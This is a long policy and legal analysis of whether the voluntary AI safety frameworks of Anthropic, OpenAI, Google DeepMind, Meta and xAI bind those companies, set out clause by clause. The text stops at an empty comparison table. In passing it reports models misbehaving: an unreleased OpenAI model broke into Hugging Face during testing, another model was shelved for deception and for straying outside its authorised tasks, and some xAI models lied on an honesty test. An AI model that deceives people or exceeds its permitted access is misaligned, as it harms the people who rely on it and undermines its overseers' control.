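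Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, wants legal liability and regulation instead. Congressman Ro Khanna's proposal is narrower. He welcomes the independent auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency rather than to the company's leaders. That change would answer much of the criticism, because the agency would have a reason to act on an unfavorable audit.

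Defenders regard the pledges as early versions of rules that nobody yet knows how to write. Londono, writing for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, calls the Joint Commitment "in many ways a positive step" but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start". This view has some merit. Voluntary measures let companies try different methods before a legislature requires one, and draft state and federal rules already include internal controls and outside auditors. The Seoul pledge also led companies to publish new frameworks.

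David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, relies instead on existing law, which he says would punish companies that neglect security. Safety advocates reply that such laws apply only after the damage is done. A promise to test before release is valuable because it applies earlier.

The defenders' case depends on the drafts eventually becoming rules, but more than three years after the White House commitments, Congress has not passed the regulation they were meant to precede. Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation, and that House Speaker Mike Johnson considers the proposals in an earlier congressional report on AI "rendered obsolete". The pledges have also not become steadily more precise. The Seoul text tied a company's conduct to thresholds and set a date for publishing them, but the Joint Commitment, two years later, has no thresholds and no such date.

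| Pledge | Is it a contract? | Firmest promise | Largest freedom kept | Who can change it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Almost certainly not: the government gave nothing in return | Outside red-teaming of covered models | Judging which models are powerful enough to count | Each company, which stated only an intention to continue | A mixture of real promises and vague ones |
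| Seoul, 2024 | Almost certainly not, for the same reason | Publishing a safety framework by February 2025 | Setting the thresholds | Each company, whose approach "may evolve" | A real promise not to deploy, but only as strict as the company's own threshold |
| Joint Commitment, 2026 | Very probably not: "morally binding" points away from legal force | Engaging an auditor and appointing a board committee | Deciding what the controls are intended to do | No stated limit on any company | Real promises about procedure, with no required level of safety |

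## The checks applied to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Each covers how the company will limit catastrophic risks from its models, but the main commitment has changed from a firm promise to a heavily qualified one. These changes show how much freedom a company gains by rewording a promise it has already made.

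No version of the policy is likely to be a contract with the public, because Anthropic calls it a "voluntary framework" and asks its readers for nothing in return. Employees have a better case under the current version, in which Anthropic promises to protect staff from retaliation if they report breaches of the policy, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage them from raising safety concerns in public. These promises concern the employees' own treatment, as did those in the handbook cases.

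### From "not to train" to "cannot commit"

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restates the company's 2023 public promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risks acceptable. Training or releasing such a model without those safeguards would have broken the promise, whatever Anthropic's competitors were doing.

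The promise had weaknesses. Anthropic decided which risks were acceptable, and it had not finished describing the safeguards, which it grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) that became stricter as models became more capable. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. For its most dangerous future models, it had therefore promised to meet a standard that, like the share scheme in Dr Pace's case, did not yet exist. This gap arguably worked against Anthropic, though, because it was supposed to wait until it had adequate safeguards.

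Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic still thinks the developer of a dangerous model should be able to make a strong argument that the model will not contribute to a catastrophe. But this is now one of the industry recommendations, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

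Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the same division. It took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December. The policy's only firm duty to delay a model is now in an appendix about competitors and applies in two situations. In other situations, Anthropic promises only that it "would strongly consider" a pause.

Suppose Anthropic has a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe, its safeguards do not work well enough, and two careless competitors are about to release similar models. Releasing the model would break the promise as worded in 2023. The current policy would not forbid the release, but Anthropic would have to consider a pause and publish an analysis of the risks. It might also need approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of its directors.

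### Who can change the policy

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect and list the differences in a changelog.

This procedure stops an executive from rewriting the policy alone, and it lets outsiders see what has changed. It also prevents Anthropic from backdating a new version to excuse an earlier breach. But Anthropic does not have to give advance notice of a change, and the change can apply to models already in training. No outsider has to consent either, because the board that approves changes acts for the company, and the trust has only a right to be consulted.

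Anthropic has sometimes changed a standard at about the time it had to meet it. In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the main biological danger came from many users gaining access to an unguarded one. Two months earlier, it had dropped a commitment to design the tests for each safety level by the time its models reached the level below. Anthropic published its reasons for both changes, and they may be good ones. But a customer whose contract incorporated the policy would still have had little protection, because Anthropic could change the standard just when it had to comply.

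### The current version, clause by clause

The board can change any part of the policy in this way. Anthropic can also revise the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap without amending the policy.

| Part of the policy | What Anthropic must do | Who judges | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry recommendations | Try to promote them, but not follow them alone | Anthropic | Not a promise to follow them |
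| Frontier Safety Roadmap | Publish safety goals and report on progress | Anthropic grades itself | A real promise to publish; the goals are only aims |
| Risk Reports | Publish one every three to six months | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A real promise to report, with no maximum level of risk |
| External review | Arrange one for heavily redacted reports on "highly capable" models | Anthropic decides which models qualify | A real but narrow promise |
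| Governance | Maintain reporting channels, staff access and a roughly yearly outside review | The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy; an outsider checks procedure | Real promises about procedure |
| Appendix A on competitors | Delay a model or improve safeguards in three situations | Anthropic | A real but narrow promise that outsiders can hardly check |

Anthropic openly declines to promise that it will follow the industry recommendations, so they are not illusory promises. Beside them, it lists its own plans in firmer language. For example, it says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, including filters at least as robust as the first ones it built. A court could compare later filters with that fixed baseline. But according to a footnote, the list only summarises commitments from elsewhere and does not indicate "any separate or additional plans". Anyone who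 wanted to enforce the baseline would therefore have to find it in another section or document.

"We will" means little in the Roadmap, because under the policy the Roadmap's goals "are not hard commitments". One goal began "We will establish an internal jailbreak-finding method", a jailbreak being a way to get round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic judged this by its own comparison of an automated system with the work of outsiders it pays to find flaws. It also undertakes to "strive to avoid" weakening a goal "simply because we are unable to achieve" it, so it could weaken a goal if it had any additional reason.

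The duty to publish Risk Reports is much firmer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August, so the next is due by February 2027, and a missed deadline would be an obvious breach. Each report must describe the risks, evidence and safeguards, and explain whether Anthropic believes the benefits justify the risks. But no finding in a report obliges the company to stop. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next.

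Their power has one significant limit. Anthropic might argue that a dangerous model adds little risk because competitors' models are dangerous anyway. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must approve the report. In this case, the trust can refuse approval rather than only advise.

Another sentence about the reports says that when Anthropic describes a safeguard, it will either keep its practice in line with the description "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". This is a real promise, because Anthropic would break it by dropping a safeguard without reporting the change. But the other side can count only on the less demanding option, which is that Anthropic will report the change later, just as the car buyer could count only on the $20 the seller would pay to back out.

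External review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust can each decide that the omissions are serious enough. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review of any report, and it must approve the reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in Anthropic.

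METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of the August report even though Anthropic had not concluded that the threshold was met. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by 15 July. An outside reviewer can therefore publicly question the judgment that determines whether a review is compulsory. Readers will find it harder to decide who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

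The governance clauses contain the most definite promises in the policy. Anthropic must share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, a number anyone inside the company could check. Before July 2026, it had to share them with all staff who held regular clearance. It must also investigate reports of breaches and commission an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its procedures. The review does not assess whether its models are safe.

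### The competitor clause as a condition

Appendix A contains three commitments. First, Anthropic will delay development and deployment if it has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, it will also delay if there is "strong evidence" that all competitors with such models can make that argument and that Anthropic's safeguards are weaker than theirs. Third, if a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but it need not delay anything.

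A promise to delay whenever no competitor is close would be real, because competitors' conduct is an outside event, like rain in an offer to sell a car if it rains tomorrow. But Anthropic's duty depends on what it has evidence of, as if the seller had promised to sell the car if he was sure it was raining. Anthropic assesses the evidence itself, and it admits that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to know whether a situation applies.

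Under this wording, Anthropic also has no duty to delay if it cannot tell how close its competitors are. It could instead have promised to delay unless it had clear evidence that a competitor would soon have a similar model. That promise would depend on the same outside event, but it would require Anthropic to delay when it was uncertain.

Even so, the clause is not illusory. Under *Mattei*, Anthropic would have to judge the evidence honestly if the clause were part of a contract. The company would break its promise if its executives concluded that they had a clear lead and went ahead without the required safety argument. A court might also expect Anthropic to look for evidence, as the home buyer in *Fry* had to look for a loan.

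A bigger limitation is the word "all". Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are about to build highly capable models, and one competitor has excellent safeguards while the other has poor ones. Neither duty to delay applies, because Anthropic is not clearly ahead and one competitor could not make a strong safety argument. The competitor with poor safeguards in effect frees Anthropic from having to match the better one, though Anthropic might still have to make an effort to copy a particular safeguard.

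Anthropic also controls the definition of "highly capable", and it has changed the threshold twice since February. In version 3.0, the threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. About five weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced this with two alternatives: a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Since version 3.4, the second alternative also requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate Anthropic had seen without such help, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further, whereas before it only had to seem possible.

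That stricter version took effect on 8 July, a week before the date by which METR thinks the models may have crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times, just short of double, from Anthropic's private figures, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. Anthropic said it had revised the definition to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and there is no evidence that it was trying to avoid a duty. In November, it announced in its share prospectus that it had met the threshold.

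The announcement may not have activated the appendix. Anthropic based the announcement on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, and according to Zinner, it had written a day earlier that its newest released model did not seem to meet the threshold. The appendix also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so the first commitment may be close to applying. But Anthropic would still need clear evidence that no competitor was near. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describing American frontier companies as "rarely more than a few months apart". If he is right, Anthropic will rarely have that evidence.

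### Should Anthropic have kept the pause commitment?

In February, Anthropic gave three reasons for restructuring the policy. The first was that the policy's thresholds had proved ambiguous. For example, Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that they were safe, but a long laboratory trial did not clearly show that they were dangerous. The second was that the American government had turned its attention from safety to competitiveness. The third was that a single company might be unable to meet the standards for the most capable models. Anthropic noted that a report by the research organisation RAND describes its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

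None of these reasons shows that Anthropic could not have kept its original promise. When it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, so ambiguity had not made the promise unworkable. Even if a required safeguard is impossible to implement, the company can keep a promise not to train without it by not training, though the pause might then last for years.

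The case for the change therefore depends on whether pausing alone would do more harm than good. Anthropic argues in the policy that if a careful company stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post supposes that AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic moves quickly but only a 60% chance if someone else does, in which case Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping. These numbers are guesses, and they matter only if Anthropic would lose its position by pausing. It probably would if it paused for several years, but it might not if it paused for several weeks.

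One objection is that Anthropic withdrew its safety promise because of competition, when such a promise is most valuable if competition makes it hard to keep. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, replies in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and points out that the new reports and Roadmap still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

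GovAI's reply is strong. Anthropic changed the policy openly and before it had reached the higher safety levels, which is far better than deleting a promise the day before a release. But Anthropic could honestly have chosen something between an unlimited pause and no unconditional pause at all, such as a promise to wait for up to two months, regardless of its competitors, whenever its safeguards fell short. This promise would have restricted the company much less than the original one and still given outsiders something to hold it to.

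Amodei now wants legislation to require what Anthropic no longer promises to do unilaterally. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that he favours "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve to match. The proposal closely resembles the 2023 commitment, except that it would bind every developer. It is consistent with Anthropic's argument about competition, but it gives the public no protection until a legislature acts.

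### The pauses of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping its unconditional commitment, Anthropic announced that it was slowing down anyway. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes voluntary actions "which we hope to formalize over time". Contract law did not require any of them. Anthropic can hold back without having promised to, as the New York creditor did when he waited two years to collect his debt. Some of the steps could become promises more easily than others.

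Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that its main purpose was to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. The dates are specific enough that starting in mid-December would contradict them, but he was mostly reporting a decision the company had already made. He also did not specify how much security or alignment had to improve, so Anthropic could start in January even if both had improved very little.

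*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports a second step, in which Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. This step is the easiest to turn into a promise because it specifies an act and a number of days. A contract would only need to define when the 14 days begin and which kinds of research count.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). This step could matter more to the public than the other two, but it is much less definite. "Keep up" is too vague for an outsider to check, so Anthropic decides when the pause ends.

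Amodei uses the language of commitment more clearly when he discusses outside evaluators. He writes that Anthropic "voluntarily and unilaterally committed" to having evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, and that they have started. Anthropic would plainly break this commitment if it had no such evaluators. He also writes that if Anthropic stopped believing that it could build AI safely, "we would stop". This resembles the 2023 pause commitment, but the condition is now the company's own belief about AI development as a whole, rather than whether a particular model has adequate safeguards.

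In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction but thinks it does not go far enough. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, want AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States seeks an international agreement. They believe it would take many years of slower development to make the risk very small, so a six-week delay would contribute little by itself.

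Others doubted that the training delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining its latest models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose a false pause. The policy's internal reporting channel and protection from retaliation would not cover that employee, because they apply to breaches of the policy and the November pauses are not part of it. The employee's best protection would be Anthropic's separate commitment not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep staff from raising safety concerns.

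Anthropic could close that gap by adding the pauses to the policy. If it added the 14-day wait, for example, employees could report a breach through the internal channel, and outside reviewers could check compliance in their yearly review. Anthropic would also need the board's approval and a public changelog entry to remove the rule. Members of the public would still have no contract to enforce.

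## The checks applied to the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Like Anthropic's safety framework, those published by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are probably not contracts with the public. The frameworks differ more on the second check. OpenAI commits to stop developing its most dangerous models, while Google DeepMind relies mainly on approval by its own governance bodies. On the third check, all four companies can rewrite their own frameworks, and three did so between April and June 2026.

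### OpenAI's duty to halt

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In each area OpenAI sets two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

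OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Its strongest promise is to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This promise is not illusory, because developing a Critical model without such a standard would break it. But OpenAI writes the standard, and in April 2025 it had not yet written it. It expected to update the framework before any model became Critical.

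The duty came into question on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, was Critical. OpenAI paused only the activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements.

OpenAI had also slowed its training because a different unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI paused its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced both that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards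 were good enough for release.

The phrase "halt further development" seems to require OpenAI to stop all work on Astra, which it never did. OpenAI's best defence is that the duty began only when it concluded that Astra was Critical, and by then it had specified the safeguards. But OpenAI chose both dates, which weakens this defence. If the framework were part of the hospital's contract, the hospital would need internal records to show that OpenAI's staff had concluded earlier that Astra was Critical.

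OpenAI also reached the Critical level without first updating the framework. This broke no promise, because it had only said that it expected to.

OpenAI may release a new version of its framework. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no replacement among its announcements from 7 October to 9 November, so the April 2025 version appears to have remained in force.

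### When a rival releases a dangerous model

Under its framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision the day after OpenAI published it.

The provision limits when and how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to support its claim that it is more protective.

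Suppose OpenAI normally requires safeguards that block 95% of attempts to misuse a model for cyberattacks, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks only 40%. OpenAI could lower its requirement to 50% and still be more protective than the rival. It might honestly conclude that this adds little risk, since attackers can already use the rival's model. OpenAI's minimum requirement would then depend on the safeguards of the least careful developer.

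Still, the provision handles uncertainty better than Anthropic's competitor clause does. OpenAI must keep its safeguards if it cannot tell what safeguards a rival has, whereas Anthropic no longer has a duty to delay if it is unsure about its competitors. The requirement of public acknowledgement is also easy to check.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without these limits. When its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments". If the group decided that weaker safeguards were sufficient because similar models were already available, OpenAI might argue that it had not adjusted its requirements and so had nothing to acknowledge. A court could answer that the specific provision on rivals should override the general one, but the text does not rule out OpenAI's argument.

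### Who decides at OpenAI

The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decisions. That person also appoints the group's members, can act without the group's participation, and can accept "any residual risks". The board can reverse these decisions.

This power to accept residual risk is OpenAI's broadest escape clause. Read alone, it would let the chief executive release a High model whatever the risk. A court would probably read it together with the duty to minimise risk first, so the chief executive could accept only the risk that remained after sufficient safeguards. But OpenAI does not define "sufficiently". AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor but says it "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI generally does not state how much assurance its safeguards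 must provide.

In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round Astra's safeguards, the model refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also relied on other protections, including monitoring, when it released Astra. OpenAI's framework sets no required refusal rate or maximum level of risk, so an outsider cannot use it to work out whether these measures together were enough.

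OpenAI also interprets the wording of its own framework. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The framework requires such models to have safeguards against misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions) before large-scale internal use. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that OpenAI acknowledged its measures might not appear to meet this standard. The company argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also act alone for long periods.

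The critics have the better argument. The framework's list of required safeguards includes no such exception, although the description of the risk beside it mentions long-range autonomy. If the text were in a contract, a judge could settle the question, and courts often read unclear standard terms against the party that wrote them. Because the text was not in a contract, OpenAI could act on its own reading.

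OpenAI was not monitoring the model that later broke into Hugging Face because, according to Constantin, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Following the critics' reading might not have prevented this, since the model was being tested and may not have been in large-scale internal use.

On the third check, OpenAI calls the framework a "living document". The advisory group reviews proposed changes, and the company's leadership decides whether to adopt them. OpenAI must review the framework at least once a year, but can change it without giving notice or getting outside consent.

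OpenAI has a slightly firmer rule for changes to a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published on 28 May to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The company must publish material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days of making them, so the public may learn of a change only after it has taken effect. The framework also lacks the duty to halt. Its highest level for cyber capability repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word, but OpenAI promises only not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

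### The promise to assist a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the final stage of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) might become a race without time for safety. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project".

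A rival would have great difficulty enforcing this promise. The rival gave OpenAI nothing in return, and OpenAI left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements". Courts are often unwilling to enforce an agreement to agree later, because they would have to invent its main terms. Competition law might also prevent two leading developers from agreeing not to compete.

The promise is not illusory, however. OpenAI gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as an example of a typical trigger. If its leaders privately believed that a careful rival had reached that point, they would break their word by continuing to compete. But they could honestly doubt the rival's values or its chances, and companies that compete for the same customers and researchers will often have such doubts about each other.

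### The computing pledge and the model OpenAI shelved

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over four years. The pledge is more definite than most of OpenAI's framework because it included an amount, a purpose and a period.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had helped lead it, wrote as he left that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that its computing budget had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests.

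These reports are strong evidence that the team did not get what its members expected, but a judge would find it harder to establish a breach. OpenAI promised the computing power to a problem, so other teams' work on that problem could count. It also did not say how it would spread the 20% over four years. If it had secured 100 units by July 2023, it could supply five units a year or all 20 in the last year, which ends in July 2027. A breach would have been easier to establish if OpenAI had promised five units a year to a named team, with yearly figures.

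By contrast, OpenAI held back a model in September 2026 although no published clause clearly required it to. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

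Under the framework, evidence that a model is well aligned is one of several ways to show that safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI could have argued that monitoring made up for the poor results and released the model. Instead, it gave up a planned release in a highly competitive market, so its internal standards had some effect on the decision. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* acknowledged that stricter requirements were slowing releases.

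A discretionary policy can therefore stop a release if the people in charge take it seriously. But a customer could not have insisted on that decision or demanded that OpenAI apply the same standard to GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November.

### Google DeepMind's internal approval

The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. It is built around critical capability levels, the points at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards.

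Google describes the framework more confidently on its website than in the document itself. On the website, Google DeepMind promises a result, calling the framework a set of protocols that "ensure" its most advanced models remain reliable, thoroughly tested and aligned with human values. In the document, it makes no such promise and describes a set of protocols that "aims to address" severe risks.

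The strongest duty is procedural. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, Google cannot deploy a model broadly until an internal governance body approves a safety case, a documented argument that the model is safe enough. Releasing a model without that approval would be a clear breach. If the body approved a weak safety case, Google would still have followed the procedure. If the duty were in a contract, a court would probably ask only whether the approval was honest.

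Google also commits to involving outside parties "where required or appropriate", which adds little to its existing duties. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the update as an improvement overall, but one with a thin new governance section and limited external accountability.

A dispute in February 2026 concerned a more objective clause in the previous version of Google's framework. Gallagher, who writes for a group that tracks companies' safety policies, reports that Google had committed to evaluate any update with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

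A spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older model, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

The inference is plausible but unproven. Even if it is correct, Google may have kept its promise, since it promised to evaluate the model and says it did. As with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the public could not check this on the day of release. The clause is still a good one, because a judge could decide whether a score that more than doubles is a "material increase" without asking what Google believed.

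On the third check, Google DeepMind says only that it will continue to develop the framework as it identifies new risks. It has published four versions since May 2024. Frontier Risk notes that the latest was the only update without a press release, so customers had to check the page to learn of the change.

An earlier version of Google's framework, from February 2025, had a much wider escape clause, in which Google warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. "May depend" is weaker than a condition, because Google did not say how many developers had to act or what it would do if they did not. OpenAI's provision on rivals would be more binding in a contract, because it specifies the event that triggers it and the limits on OpenAI's response.

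### Meta and the word "uniquely"

Meta's current framework is version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta announced it on 8 April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, describing it as a more rigorous version of its original Frontier AI Framework.

That original, from February 2025, contained a duty as strong as OpenAI's. Meta would stop developing a model if the model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta had listed and Meta could not reduce the risk enough. While development was stopped, Meta would protect the model from theft as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

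The word "uniquely" greatly narrowed Meta's duty. If a rival had already released a model that could guide an attacker through a biological attack, and Meta then built one that could do the same, Meta could argue that its model enabled nothing unique and proceed. OpenAI would have to announce publicly that it was lowering its safeguards because of a rival, but Meta could reach a similar result by applying its own definition. OpenAI also tracks only risks that are "net new", among other criteria, and credits Meta's framework with partly inspiring those criteria.

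The phrase "commercially practicable" is also troubling in a promise about theft, because it seems to let Meta decline a protection that costs too much, even for a model it considers too dangerous to develop further. The phrase is not empty, though, since a court could test it against what similar companies spend.

Meta replaced this text after 14 months. If a customer's contract named the February 2025 version, Meta would still have the duty to stop, but if the contract referred to the framework "as amended", the new text would apply.

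### xAI's 50% limit

xAI adopted the most easily checked limit of the four companies. According to Gallagher, its August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model stays honest under pressure. An outsider who ran the test could see whether a model had passed.

One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it acts on its own, as coding agents do. xAI's next example, Grok 4.1 Thinking, was closer to the limit, at 49%.

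xAI could have found a better defence in its own introduction. There, xAI (2025) described the framework's thresholds, metrics and procedures as ones that it "may utilize". If "may" governs the MASK limit, xAI was free to ignore it, and a clear number becomes an illusory promise. A judge might instead give priority to the specific limit, since a release rule that xAI could ignore would be pointless. In that case, the release of Grok Code Fast 1 would look like a breach unless some other part of the text excluded coding models.

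The episode also shows that a precise number has little effect unless someone can enforce it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a three-part test of accountability: outsiders can observe what an organisation does, a competent body can make it justify its conduct, and that body can impose consequences. The MASK score met the first part, but no outside body could require xAI to defend its exception for coding or to delay the release.

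xAI has since replaced the framework twice. In the version of 31 December 2025, xAI (2025) stated that it complied with California's law on frontier AI and that it "plans to continuously review and adjust" the text. This wording gives readers fair warning of changes but puts no limit on them.

In the current version of its framework, dated 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) sorts the behaviour it evaluates into vulnerability to abuse, concerning tendencies such as deceiving users, and capabilities that could serve both good and harmful ends. It also writes that "we characterize our understanding of different risk scenarios". Such sentences help readers understand the company's views but do not commit it to act on them.

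### What a court could enforce

Suppose a bank buys access to models from all four companies under contracts that incorporate their frameworks, so that consideration is no longer a problem.

A court could most easily enforce clauses that specify an act or a measurable result. OpenAI would be in breach if it lowered its safeguards because of a rival without publicly acknowledging that it had done so. Google would be in breach if it released a model broadly before its governance body had approved the safety case. xAI's 50% limit would also be enforceable if the contract used the August 2025 text and the court did not read "may utilize" as making the limit optional.

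The duties of OpenAI and Meta to stop development are enforceable too, but the bank would usually have to show that the company had not judged its model honestly. This is a weak safeguard, because people with a lot at stake can persuade themselves that a model is safe, and a court that asks only about honesty would then have no reason to intervene. According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

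The bank would gain very little from Google's aim to address risks or xAI's plan to review its framework.

The table compares each company's clearest duty. The Meta and xAI clauses come from versions that those companies have since replaced.

| Company | Trigger | Required action | Judge | Escape | Amendment rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
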